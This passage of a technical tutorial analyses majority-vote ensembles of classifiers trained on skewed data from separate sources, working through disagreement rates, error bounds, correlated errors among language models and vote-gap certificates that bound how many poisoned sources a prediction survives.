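|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 1, 1 | 17 | 7 | 7, 3 | 21 | 4 |
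| 2 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 24 | 6 | 6, 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 5 | 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 24 | 6 | 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| All four | | 95 of 180 | 6 on average | | 95 of 180 | 1.5 on average |

Both ensembles have a disagreement rate of 52.8%. They also have the same number of disagreeing pairs on photograph 2, but three voters in ensemble A would have to change their votes before a runner-up tied with the winner, compared with one in ensemble B.

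The difference comes from where the dissenting votes go. In A they are spread over several classes, as might happen when voters guess from different stocks. In B they all go to one other class, as they would if the retailers used two conflicting definitions of a dress. An attacker needs a strong runner-up, and B has one on every photograph.

The disagreement rate is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites a 2003 comparison by Kuncheva and Whitaker, who found only a weak and inconsistent link between such measures and ensemble accuracy on real problems. A builder should therefore report how many test inputs have each vote gap, not just the average gap, because a few unanimous votes can raise the average even when many votes are nearly tied.

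### Taking the measurements

All voters must classify the same inputs, and none may have trained on them. The test set should resemble the photographs that the ensemble will classify in use. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of pain intensity change based on multi-center survey data* (2024) describes a simple way to build a test set from several sources. Each region set aside 20% of its data, and every model was tested on the combined set. Similarly, in Chaudhari and colleagues' SafeNet, each owner contributes a random 10% of its data for validation.

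A poisoned retailer also contributes photographs to this test set, which can distort the results. If all ten retailers contribute equally, it supplies a tenth of the photographs and perhaps most of those showing its speciality. Reporting the results separately for each retailer's photographs makes this distortion easier to see.

Retailers who won't share even test photographs can run all ten models themselves and report only counts. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) shows how to combine such reports for groups of jointly trained models. One of its measures, ambiguity, is the share of inputs on which at least one model differs from a reference model. For an ensemble, the joint vote can serve as the reference. Each source computes its own ambiguity, and averaging these values, weighted by each source's number of test inputs,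 gives the ambiguity for the pooled data. The disagreement rate can be combined in the same way.

Discrepancy, a related measure, is the largest share of inputs on which any single model differs from the reference. Heilmann and colleagues combine it across sources by weighting each source's figure by its share of the data and taking the largest result, which can understate discrepancy. If one model differs from the joint vote on 10% of the inputs at each of two equally large sources, their rule gives 5%, although the pooled figure is 10%. It is safer to add up each model's differing inputs across the sources first and then take the maximum.

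Some systems hide individual votes. In the one Seo and colleagues describe, nobody sees an individual model's prediction unencrypted, so the builder would have to measure agreement inside the encrypted protocol or before launch.

Figures for each class matter because an overall rate can hide a class on which the vote barely works. Suppose bags make up 2% of the test photographs, and pairs of voters disagree on 80% of the bags but on only 5% of everything else. The overall disagreement rate is then only 6.5%. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) reports a similar contrast between tasks in a real system, where two models with different designs disagreed on 26.8% of test examples in one task and 4.1% in another, but 14.2% overall. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also found that the correlation between two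 models' errors can differ between good and bad cases, so agreement on errors is worth calculating for each class too.

Each class needs enough photographs to give a reasonably precise estimate of its disagreement rate. With 100 photographs of bags and a true disagreement rate of 10%, the estimate for one pair of voters has a standard error of three percentage points. At that precision, ten classes would need about 1,000 labelled photographs, and the builder would have to oversample the rare classes. The builder can then reweight the classes to get an overall rate.

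Agreement between models from different sources should be compared with agreement between models trained on the same data, which is itself imperfect. When Cohen and colleagues retrained models on the same X-rays with different random starting values, κ was only 75% to 86%. A retailer can measure its own baseline by training twice on the same photographs and comparing the two models. Only disagreement beyond that baseline needs to be explained by differences between sources.

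### Using inputs without labels

The disagreement rate and the vote gap don't require labels, so a builder can calculate both on new photographs, including queries that arrive after launch. If narrow gaps became more common, that would be an early sign that customers are sending photographs of garments that few retailers stock.

Measured agreement still depends on the choice of inputs. When the task was to classify CIFAR-10 images, Ying and Tian gave some competing methods 5,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 on which to compare models. CIFAR-100 contains other kinds of object, so although these images may be good enough for training, the voters' agreement on them is a poor guide to their agreement on the real task.

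When models output probabilities, disagreement can show up before any vote changes. Ying and Tian average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's output and a combined output. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Without labels, however, a builder can't tell useful disagreement from harmful disagreement. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives an exact relation for two classes:

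error of the vote = average error of the voters − D_good + D_bad.

D_good is the share of all votes that go against the joint prediction when it is right, so these votes are mistakes. D_bad is the share of all votes that go against the joint prediction when it is wrong. With two classes, the votes in D_bad are all correct. With more classes, the relation still holds if D_bad counts only votes for the correct class. Separating D_good from D_bad requires knowing when the joint prediction was right.

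Two models can also agree and both be wrong. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a triage system with two models on 82,332 cases. Both models were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred where the two models agreed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have missed those errors.

Ying and Tian's results also suggest that checking predictions against true labels can reveal errors that can't be found by measuring disagreement alone. On pictures of house numbers, with 50 sources and α = 0.3, giving less weight to examples on which the models disagreed raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Also checking the models' combined prediction against the true label raised it by another 7.7 points.

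A builder with a small labelling budget can group unlabelled photographs by vote gap and label a random sample from each group, including the photographs on which the vote was unanimous. This gives an estimated error rate for each gap and may reveal a mistake that all the voters share.

### How much the vote gained in SafeNet

In 2022, Chaudhari and colleagues compared a single owner's model with the vote on five datasets. They divided the first four datasets in the table among owners using a Dirichlet distribution with their default α of 10. For EMNIST, each owner was one writer. The Adult dataset contains census records in two classes, income above or below $50,000.

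| Dataset | Owners | Accuracy of one owner's model | Accuracy of the vote | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 80.05% | 89.48% | 9.43 | 47% |
| Adult | 20 | 77.32% | 81.41% | 4.09 | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 71.68% | 83.26% | 11.58 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.03% | 62.76% | 8.73 | 19% |
| EMNIST | 100 | 54.05% | 79.19% | 25.14 | 55% |

The gains here are the differences between the two accuracies. The gains printed in the paper, 9.03 for MNIST and 11.53 for Fashion-MNIST, don't match its accuracies.

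The gains also give a minimum for disagreement. By the relation above, the gain equals D_good − D_bad, so D_good must be at least as large. If the accuracy for one owner's model is the average over all owners, at least 25 of every 100 votes on EMNIST were wrong but outvoted. On Adult, the minimum is about four in 100.

The small gain on Adult makes sense, because with only two classes, all wrong votes go to the same class. On CIFAR-10, the voters shared every layer but the last, which probably made their mistakes more alike. EMNIST had the most voters, and each learned from only one person's handwriting, so the vote could correct many mistakes that were particular to one voter. These explanations are plausible but untested, since the datasets also differ in difficulty and in the type of model used. The skew at α = 10 is moderate, so the gains may not hold when sources lack whole classes.

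### Recent measurements

Few studies directly measure how disagreement changes with skew. Studies of skewed sources mostly report accuracy, and studies that report disagreement often compare models with different designs.

As expected, accuracy fell in two studies as the sources' data became more different. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025), the accuracy of jointly trained models fell more sharply once the distance between the sources' data, on a scale from 0 to 1, passed 0.75. For separately trained models, *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of an equally weighted ensemble of 20 sources on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.40% at α = 0.1 to 15.66% at α = 0.01. Neither result shows how much of the loss came from models disagreeing and how much from each model being less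 accurate.

Anyone who publishes disagreement rates should also report the average share of a source's largest class, because this measure of skew can be compared even when papers use different conventions for α. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 this share was 65.7% at α = 0.1 and 10.6% with an even split. The 65.7% figure is closer to the α = 1 row of the earlier table than to its α = 0.1 row, probably because the two use different conventions for α.

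There is more evidence on shared errors, but it comes from language models rather than deliberately skewed sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one of its two sets of test results, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. In the other, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak voters with better ones may raise accuracy but still leave mistakes that voting cannot correct.

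## Estimating the error of the vote

Once the retailers know how often their models agree, they can estimate how often the vote will be wrong. The vote's error depends on which models err together as well as on their average error. Nine models with an average error of one third can produce a vote that is always right or one that is wrong on 60% of photographs. The estimates below assume that none of the training data are poisoned.

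### Condorcet's theorem

The oldest estimate comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in 1785 how likely a majority is to reach the right verdict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability p, and that they err independently. The majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows if p is above 1/2, but falls if p is below 1/2.

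To see why, add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict if the deciding voter was wrong and both new voters are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right verdict if the deciding voter was right and both new voters are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above 1/2.

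For m independent voters, with m odd, who each err with probability e, the binomial formula gives the error of the vote:

vote error = Σ_{k > m/2} C(m, k) eᵏ (1 − e)^(m−k).

With e = 1/3, the vote is wrong 25.9% of the time with three voters, 14.5% with nine and 4.2% with 25.

### Why different data break the assumptions

This formula can greatly underestimate the error when voters are trained on separate sources. In the SafeNet test on the two-class Adult data, a single owner's model erred on 22.7% of the records. If all 20 owners' models had that error rate and erred independently, the vote would be wrong on about 0.4% of records, counting half the ties as errors. The measured error was 18.6%, probably in part because census records don't reveal everyone's income, so all the models tend to err on the same people.

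Label skew undermines both of Condorcet's assumptions. A model from a retailer that sells no coats may be right on 90% of all photographs but on almost none of the coats, so no single p describes its accuracy. If several retailers sell no coats, their models also err on the same photographs.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of lecture slides, traces this tension to common causes of votes, such as misleading evidence that every voter sees. Independence is plausible only if we hold all these common causes fixed. But on a misleading case, a voter's chance of being right may well be below 1/2, so the competence assumption has to change too.

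Suppose two thirds of the photographs are clear, and each of nine voters errs on them with probability 10%. The rest are misleading, such as those of long cardigans that look like coats, and each voter errs on them with probability 80%. Each voter's average error is therefore one third. Within each type of photograph the voters err independently, yet the vote is wrong on 32.7% of all photographs, because it gets nearly every misleading one wrong. Adding voters would not help, since the error would move towards 33.3%, the share of misleading photographs.

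### Four ensembles with the same average error

Suppose nine retailers vote only on whether a photograph shows a coat. With two options and nine voters, there are no ties, and the vote is wrong exactly when five or more voters err. The vote's error rate can vary widely even when the voters' average error rate is fixed at one third.

If the models err independently, the vote is wrong on 14.5% of photographs. If they all make identical mistakes, as nine copies of one model would, the vote is wrong on 33.3%. If exactly three models err on every photograph, but a different three each time, the other six outvote them and the vote is never wrong.

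In the worst case, five of the nine models err together on 60% of the photographs and no model errs on the rest. The average error is still 5/9 × 60%, or 33.3%, but the five form a majority whenever they err, so the vote is wrong on 60%.

Label skew produces this pattern when most sources lack the same class and that class is common in customers' photographs. If five retailers sell no coats, their models answer "not a coat" to everything. If 60% of customers' photographs show coats, the vote is wrong on all of those, even if the models from the four retailers that do sell coats recognise every one. A shared labelling rule can have the same effect, for example if five retailers don't count parkas as coats.

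Gaps in the training data do little harm if the sources lack different classes. Suppose nine retailers sort garments into nine classes and each retailer lacks three of them. If every class is missing from exactly three retailers, six of the nine models have been trained on any given class, and those six outvote the other three if they recognise it. A builder should therefore count how many sources have enough examples of each class, because the sources' average skew doesn't show whether their gaps coincide.

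### Bounds on the error

A majority vote can do worse than its average member but never more than twice as badly, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Let W be the share of voters who err on a given input, so that the average of W over all inputs is the average error e. Whenever the vote is wrong, W is at least 1/2. If the vote is wrong on 60% of inputs, those inputs alone contribute at least 30 points to the average error. In general,

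vote error ≤ 2e.

With nine voters, the vote is wrong only if at least five err, so the factor is 9/5 instead of 2. For an average error of one third, the vote's error is therefore at most 60%, and the retailers without coats reach this maximum. Theisen and colleagues use the same construction to show that the factor of two can't be lowered without further assumptions. In their example, just over half of the voters err on the same small share of inputs and the others never err.

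A tighter bound needs to take into account how often voters err together. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, use T, the chance that two voters drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, both err on an input. T equals the average of W². Since W² is at least 1/4 whenever the vote is wrong, the vote error is at most 4T. With two classes, two voters disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so T = e − D*/2 and

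vote error ≤ 4e − 2D*.

D* is the disagreement rate when a voter can be paired with itself. It equals (1 − 1/m) times D, the rate for pairs of different voters. The bound is better than 2e when D* exceeds e. Estimating D* needs no labels, but Masegosa and colleagues find that this helps only when there is far more unlabelled than labelled data.

An older result, the C-bound, is at least as tight as 4T, provided that the average error is below 1/2:

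vote error ≤ (T − e²) / (T − e + 1/4).

It is harder to use because T and e also appear in the denominator, where small measurement errors can change the result considerably. The table shows the three bounds applied to the nine retailers.

| How the nine voters err | D* | Actual vote error | 2e | 4e − 2D* | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different three on each photograph | 44.4% | 0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 0% |
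| Independently | 39.5% | 14.5% | 66.7% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| All together | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | Above 100% | 88.9% |
| Five together on 60% of photographs | 29.6% | 60% | 66.7% | 74.1% | 72.7% |

Most of these bounds are too loose to serve as estimates. A builder with 1,000 labelled photographs can get a better estimate by running the vote on them and counting its errors. If the true error rate is 20%, this estimate has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. The bounds are more useful for understanding what makes a vote fail and for judging whether more voters would help.

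### The competence condition

Theisen and colleagues looked for a condition that rules out the worst cases and explains why votes in practice rarely do worse than their average member. They call an ensemble competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

The left side is the share of inputs on which at least t but less than half of the voters err. The right side is the share on which at least half err but at least t of the voters are right. Narrow successes must therefore be at least as common as equally narrow failures. This condition describes the whole ensemble, unlike Condorcet's competence, which describes a single voter.

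Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble's vote error is never higher than its voters' average error. The proof compares the two errors on each input, where W is the share of voters who are wrong. When most voters are right, the input adds nothing to the vote error and W to the average error. When the vote fails, the input adds 1 to the vote error but only W to the average error, which is 1 − W less. Competence makes it possible to match each failure in which a share s of the voters was right with a success in which at least s were wrong. The success then raises the average error relative to the vote error by at least as much as the failure lowers it, so the average error can't be lower overall.

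The ensemble with five retailers that sell no coats fails this test. Five ninths of the voters are wrong on coats, which are 60% of the photographs, and none are wrong on anything else. At t = 4/9, the left side of the condition is therefore 0 and the right side is 60%.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee competence either. If only 20% of the photographs showed coats, the vote would be right on 80%, but the left side at t = 4/9 would still be 0. The vote error would be 20%, higher than the average error of 11.1%.

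The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ensemble that faced misleading cardigans also fails it, because at t = 2/9 the left side is 15.6% and the right side is 18.2%, but its vote still does slightly better than its average member.

With nine voters, a builder can check competence with five comparisons on labelled photographs. Photographs on which four voters err must be at least as common as those on which five do. Photographs with three or four errors must be at least as common as those with five or six, and so on until all photographs are covered. The check is worth repeating for each class, as with agreement.

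With more than two classes, the check can be too strict. If four of ten models vote "shirt", three "coat" and three "pullover" for a picture of a shirt, W is 60%, but the vote is right.

Another difficulty with ten voters is that the condition fails at t = 1/2 if exactly five of them err on even one photograph. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, solve this by counting such photographs on the left side of the condition instead of the right. They also break exact ties by giving one voter slightly more weight than another, and show that this preserves the guarantee.

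Theisen and colleagues found their ensembles competent in nearly all their tests, which covered text, tabular data and images, including deliberately corrupted ones. The two exceptions were small violations by groups of 25 language models trained on text tasks, which they say may be noise from small datasets. But the voters in each ensemble were trained on the same dataset or on random resamples of it. The results therefore make competence plausible for voters trained on hashed parts of pooled data, but they are not evidence of competence for voters trained on sources with different classes.

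### The disagreement-error ratio

Competence guarantees only that voting does no harm on average. To estimate how much it helps, Theisen and colleagues define the improvement rate as the share of the average error that the vote removes, (e − vote error)/e. They relate it to the disagreement-error ratio r = D*/e. For a competent ensemble with K classes,

r ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) r − (3K − 4)/K.

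The upper bound holds even without competence, because a vote can correct a voter only where the voter disagrees with the joint prediction, and voters disagree with that prediction no more often, on average, than with each other. In the SafeNet experiments, the vote removed 55% of the average error on the EMNIST handwriting data, so r must have been at least 0.55 if the single-owner accuracy was typical.

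With two classes, the lower bound is r − 1, so it guarantees an improvement only if r is above 1. With ten classes, the bound is 1.8r − 2.6, so r has to exceed about 1.44.

For nine independent voters with an error of one third, r is 1.19. The theorem guarantees that the vote removes at least 19% of the average error, and it actually removes 57%. In the ensemble that lacks coats, r is 0.89. If that ensemble were competent, its improvement rate would be between 0 and 89%, but its rate is −80%. A builder who calculates r without checking competence would not notice that the vote increases the error.

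In tests by Theisen and colleagues, the improvement rate rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Neural networks large enough to fit all their training examples often had ratios below 1 and gained little from voting. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained more. A retailer's large network trained on a few hundred photographs will probably fit them all, but its training data also differ from those of the other networks, a case these tests didn't cover.

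### How many voters are enough

Kim and colleagues estimate the error of a large ensemble from only three of its members. They start from what they call polarization, the share of inputs on which more than half the voters err, divided by T. It always lies between 0 and 4, and is at most 2 for competent ensembles. They conjecture that it is at most 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit all their training examples. All but one of the networks of this kind that they plotted stayed below that limit.

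If polarization is about 4/3, the vote error is about 4/3 × T. Let T₂ be the chance that two different voters both err. For N voters,

T = T₂ + (e − T₂)/N,

so three voters are enough to estimate e and T₂ and then calculate the result for any N. Suppose the average error is 20% and two different voters both err on 10% of inputs. The estimated vote error is 17.8% with three voters, 14.8% with nine, 13.9% with 25 and 13.3% with an unlimited number. Going from nine voters to 25 would gain less than a point.

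Such predictions closely matched the measured errors in five tests on images. But the method assumes that further voters will resemble the first three. That was reasonable in those tests because the networks in each one had all learned from the same data. For the nine retailers, five of which sell no coats, the rule 4/3 × T gives 24.7%, but the true error is 60%. The polarization of that ensemble is 3.24, well above 4/3.

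Adding voters makes this ensemble less accurate. If a builder chooses the members at random from the nine retailers, the expected vote error rises from 33.3% with one member to 35.7% with three, 38.6% with five, 43.3% with seven and 60% with all nine. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote gets worse as voters are added if each voter is right less than half the time, and a randomly chosen retailer recognises a coat with a probability of only 4/9. A builder can plot the error against the number of members using the models' predictions on labelled photographs, and should be suspicious if it rises for any class.

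### When disagreement helps and when it harms

Disagreement between models improves the bounds, but the disagreement caused by differences between sources makes the vote fail on coats. Both are possible because the disagreement rate doesn't measure whether the majority is correct.

Suppose one of the five retailers that sell no coats starts selling them and its model learns to recognise them. The vote on each coat changes from five to four against "coat" to five to four in favour. The disagreement rate stays at 33.3%, because 20 of the 36 pairs of models still disagree on every coat, but the vote error falls from 60% to 0.

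The size of the harm can be calculated from the earlier relation between the vote error and the average error. In the original ensemble of nine, the vote never corrects a mistake, and the four informed retailers' correct but outvoted answers make up 26.7% of all votes. Adding this to the average error of 33.3% gives a vote error of 60%.

Disagreement helps when errors are spread across voters or, with many classes, across wrong answers, but it harms when uninformed voters choose the same wrong answer and outnumber the informed ones. To tell which is happening, a builder can compare, for each class, the average number of votes for the correct answer and for the most popular wrong one. If the wrong answer gets more votes, adding a source that lacks the class will make the vote on that class worse, while adding one with good examples of it may put the correct answer ahead.

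### Correlated errors between language models

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, which share errors partly because their training data overlap, not because they lack the same classes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies Condorcet's theorem to groups of them and notes that this overlap makes full independence unattainable.

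*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 12.7% expected by chance, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33.3%. Having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, so choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the shared error. The chance rates assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting. In practice some are more tempting than others, so some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

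Li and Hai estimated what such correlation does to a vote in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as checking claims against evidence and finding faults in computer code. Their simplest model gives every voter a hidden score, of which one part is common to all voters and the rest is its own. The correlation ρ between two voters' scores measures how large the common part is. If each voter is right with probability p, adding voters can't reduce the error below

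Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. For voters with an error of one third, this puts the floor at 28.9%, however many of them vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit and shows that, when voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, no other way of combining their votes does better.

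The formula gives a ρ of about 0.7 for SafeNet's results on the Adult dataset. This estimate is rough because it treats all 20 owners' models as alike, but it suggests that models trained on separate sources can share as many errors as language models do.

Li and Hai also tested whether measured correlations improve predictions. They estimated the voters' accuracy and correlations on half of the items and predicted the loss, a weighted count of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, on the other half. The fit (R²) was 0.840 when they assumed the voters were independent and 0.967 when they used the measured correlations. When they sampled the same model three times, the median correlation between its answers was 1.00, and a majority vote of the three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

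Another way to express this is to count how many independent voters a group is worth. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, calculates this for n voters as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between errors rather than between hidden scores. Nine voters with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of variance, which stops shrinking as voters are added if their errors remain correlated.

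In two recent tests, voting gained little or nothing over the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten possible three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

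Neither result contradicts the theorem on competent ensembles, which compares the vote with the average member, not the best one. A builder with labelled data can identify the best member, so the vote should also be compared with that model. The retailers may still prefer a slightly less accurate vote because it protects against poisoning.

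## Calculating how many poisoned sources a prediction survives

The builder can calculate from the vote counts how many poisoned sources each prediction is certain to survive. This number differs from one photograph to the next. The calculation requires no assumption about how often the models err or whether they err together.

### The vote-gap certificate

Suppose each poisoned source controls one voter, the winning class has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂. The prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisoned voters is at most

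t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈…⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this for SafeNet. An attacker does the most damage by switching a voter from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After t such switches the gap is still at least c₁ − c₂ − 2t. This is above zero because t is always less than half the original gap. No other class can overtake the winner either, since every other class starts at least as far behind as the runner-up.

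Suppose 12 of 20 models vote "shirt", five vote "coat" and three vote for other classes. The gap is 7, so t = ⌈3.5⌉ − 1 = 3. If three votes switched from "shirt" to "coat", "shirt" would still lead by nine to eight, but a fourth switch would put "coat" ahead by the same margin. If the vote is instead seven to five, with the other eight votes spread over several classes, the gap is 2 and t = 0, because one switch produces a tie at six.

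Whether a tie changes the prediction depends on the tie rule. SafeNet's formula assumes that it does. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number and take this into account in their certificate:

t = ⌊(c₁ − max(v_k + 1[k < winner]))/2⌋.

Here ⌊…⌋ means rounding down, v_k is the number of votes for class k, and the maximum runs over all classes except the winner. A rival with a lower class number than the winner gets an extra vote because it would win a tie. If "shirt" comes before "coat" in the numbering, the prediction with seven votes to five survives one poisoned voter instead of none. The two formulas can differ only when the gap in votes is even, and then by one voter. SafeNet's formula is the one to use for ensembles that break ties at random.

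In practice, some of the counted votes may already come from poisoned models. The certificate still applies, because replacing up to t poisoned models with honest ones also changes at most t votes. If the count is 12 to 5 and no more than three of the 20 sources are poisoned, 20 honest models would have produced the same result.

A corrupted supplier shared by several models counts as one poisoned voter for each of them. The 12-to-five prediction therefore survives a corrupted labelling company that serves three retailers, but not if a fourth retailer is also poisoned.

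SafeNet can also add random noise to the vote counts so that the result reveals little about any one owner's data. Replacing one owner's model changes two counts by one vote each. To hide this change, Chaudhari and colleagues add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of four votes. A lead of seven is less than twice that, so a certificate calculated from the noisy counts holds only with some probability. With only 20 voters, this much privacy weakens the certificate considerably.

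### Certified accuracy

The certificate shows that poisoning can't change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. If all ten retailers' models classify a long cardigan as a coat, the gap is 10 and the wrong prediction survives four poisoned retailers.

Chen and colleagues calculated certificates for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 50 voters trained on separate hashed parts of the data. Of the 7,268 predictions certified against five added or deleted training images, 1,404 (19%) were wrong.

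Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and whose certificates cover the stated number of poisoned sources. In SafeNet's test on CIFAR-10 with ten owners, it was 62.8% with no poisoned owners, 51.9% with one and 39.8% with two. By the formula, a prediction needs a gap of at least three votes to survive one poisoned owner and at least five to survive two. So about 11% of the images were classified correctly with a gap of two or less, and another 12% with a gap of three or four.

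On an easier task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Chaudhari and colleagues report certified robustness against up to nine poisoned owners out of 20. By their formula, tolerating nine requires all 20 models to agree, since a vote of 19 to one gives t = 8.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. With one poisoned owner, SafeNet would classify at least 51.9% of those CIFAR-10 images correctly, whatever the attack. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the limit is calculated as if the attacker could pick a different owner for each image. A builder should also calculate certified accuracy for each class, as with the disagreement rate.

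### Estimating the tolerance in advance

Chaudhari and colleagues give a second guarantee (Theorem 6) that a builder can use to estimate, before any votes are cast, how many poisoned sources an ensemble could tolerate on a typical photograph. It uses only the number of voters m, the number of poisoned voters t and the highest error rate p of any clean voter. It assumes that all poisoned voters err on the photograph and that clean voters err independently.

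The expected number of wrong votes is then at most t + (m − t)p. A vote is certain to be right if fewer than half the voters err. For the expected number to stay below m/2,

t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

With 20 voters and an error rate of 20%, the limit is 7.5, so the ensemble could have up to seven poisoned voters.

Staying below the limit doesn't make a correct vote likely, since the number of errors varies around its expected value. With four poisoned voters, the vote is right if at most five of the 16 clean voters err, and the binomial formula puts the probability of this at 91.8%. The theorem instead uses a Chernoff bound, a general limit on how likely a sum of independent events is to exceed its mean by a given amount:

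probability of a correct vote ≥ 1 − exp(−δ²μ/(2 + δ)), with μ = (m − t)p and δ = (m − 2t)/(2μ) − 1.

Here μ is 3.2, δ is 0.875 and the guaranteed probability is only 57.3%. The full theorem multiplies this by the probability that SafeNet's accuracy check keeps every clean model, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

| Poisoned voters out of 20 | Wrong clean votes that the vote can absorb | Probability of a correct vote (binomial) | Guarantee from the Chernoff bound |
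|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 20 | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 7 of 18 | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 5 of 16 | 91.8% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 3 of 14 | 69.8% | 19.1% |
| 7 | 2 of 13 | 50.2% | 2.8% |

For 20 voters, a spreadsheet can calculate the binomial probability exactly, so a builder has no reason to use the Chernoff bound. The last row also shows that Chaudhari and colleagues' informal version of the theorem overstates how reliable the vote is near the limit, because it describes the vote as correct "with high probability" whenever the number of poisoned sources is below the limit.

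The limit on the number of poisoned voters falls quickly as the clean voters' error rate rises. With 20 voters in total, the limit is 8.9 at an error rate of 10%, 5.7 at 30%, 3.3 at 40% and 1.8 at 45%. It reaches zero at 50%, because the clean voters alone would be wrong half the time.

The vote-gap certificate is stricter than this limit because it assumes that the attacker corrupts only models that would have been right. If 16 of 20 clean models are right and the other four agree on a wrong class, the certificate covers five poisoned voters, while the limit allows seven. In the average-case calculation, a fifth of the corrupted models would have been wrong anyway, so corrupting them removes no correct votes.

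When photographs are sorted into more than two classes, the theorem can be too pessimistic, because it assumes the vote is lost once half the voters err, even if their errors are spread over several classes. Chaudhari and colleagues applied it to ten models that classify clothing, two of them poisoned. In that case, the theorem requires the clean models to have error rates below 37.5%. In their experiment, the success rate of the backdoor attack stayed the same even with three poisoned owners.

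The theorem can greatly overestimate the vote's accuracy when sources are skewed, because skew breaks both of its assumptions about clean voters. Suppose 16 of 20 models are clean and four are poisoned, but seven of the clean models come from retailers that sell no coats and so misclassify every coat. If 45% of the photographs show coats and the clean models make no other mistakes, these seven and the four poisoned models outvote the other nine on every coat, and the vote is right only 55% of the time. The clean models' average error is 19.7%, and using that as p in the theorem gives an expected accuracy of about 92%.

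The theorem requires the models' highest error rate, not their average, on the kind of photograph in question. On coats, the highest error rate is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Even if all the models have the same error rate, they may err on the same photographs. If 20 clean models all err on the same 20% of photographs, the vote is right 80% of the time, compared with 92.4% in the table.

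The vote-gap certificate remains valid in both cases. Skew affects it only by narrowing the gaps, and this shows in the counts.

### A run-off between the top two classes

In the vote of seven to five, eight of the 20 models chose neither "shirt" nor "coat", so the certificate does not use them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these models too by adding a second round. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the two leading classes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, and the class with more votes wins.

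Suppose the first round gives "shirt" seven votes, "coat" five, "pullover" four and "T-shirt" four. In the second round, "shirt" faces "coat", and six of the eight models that chose neither score "shirt" higher, so "shirt" wins by 13 to seven. If ties go against "shirt", an attacker has to switch three models to change the second-round result.

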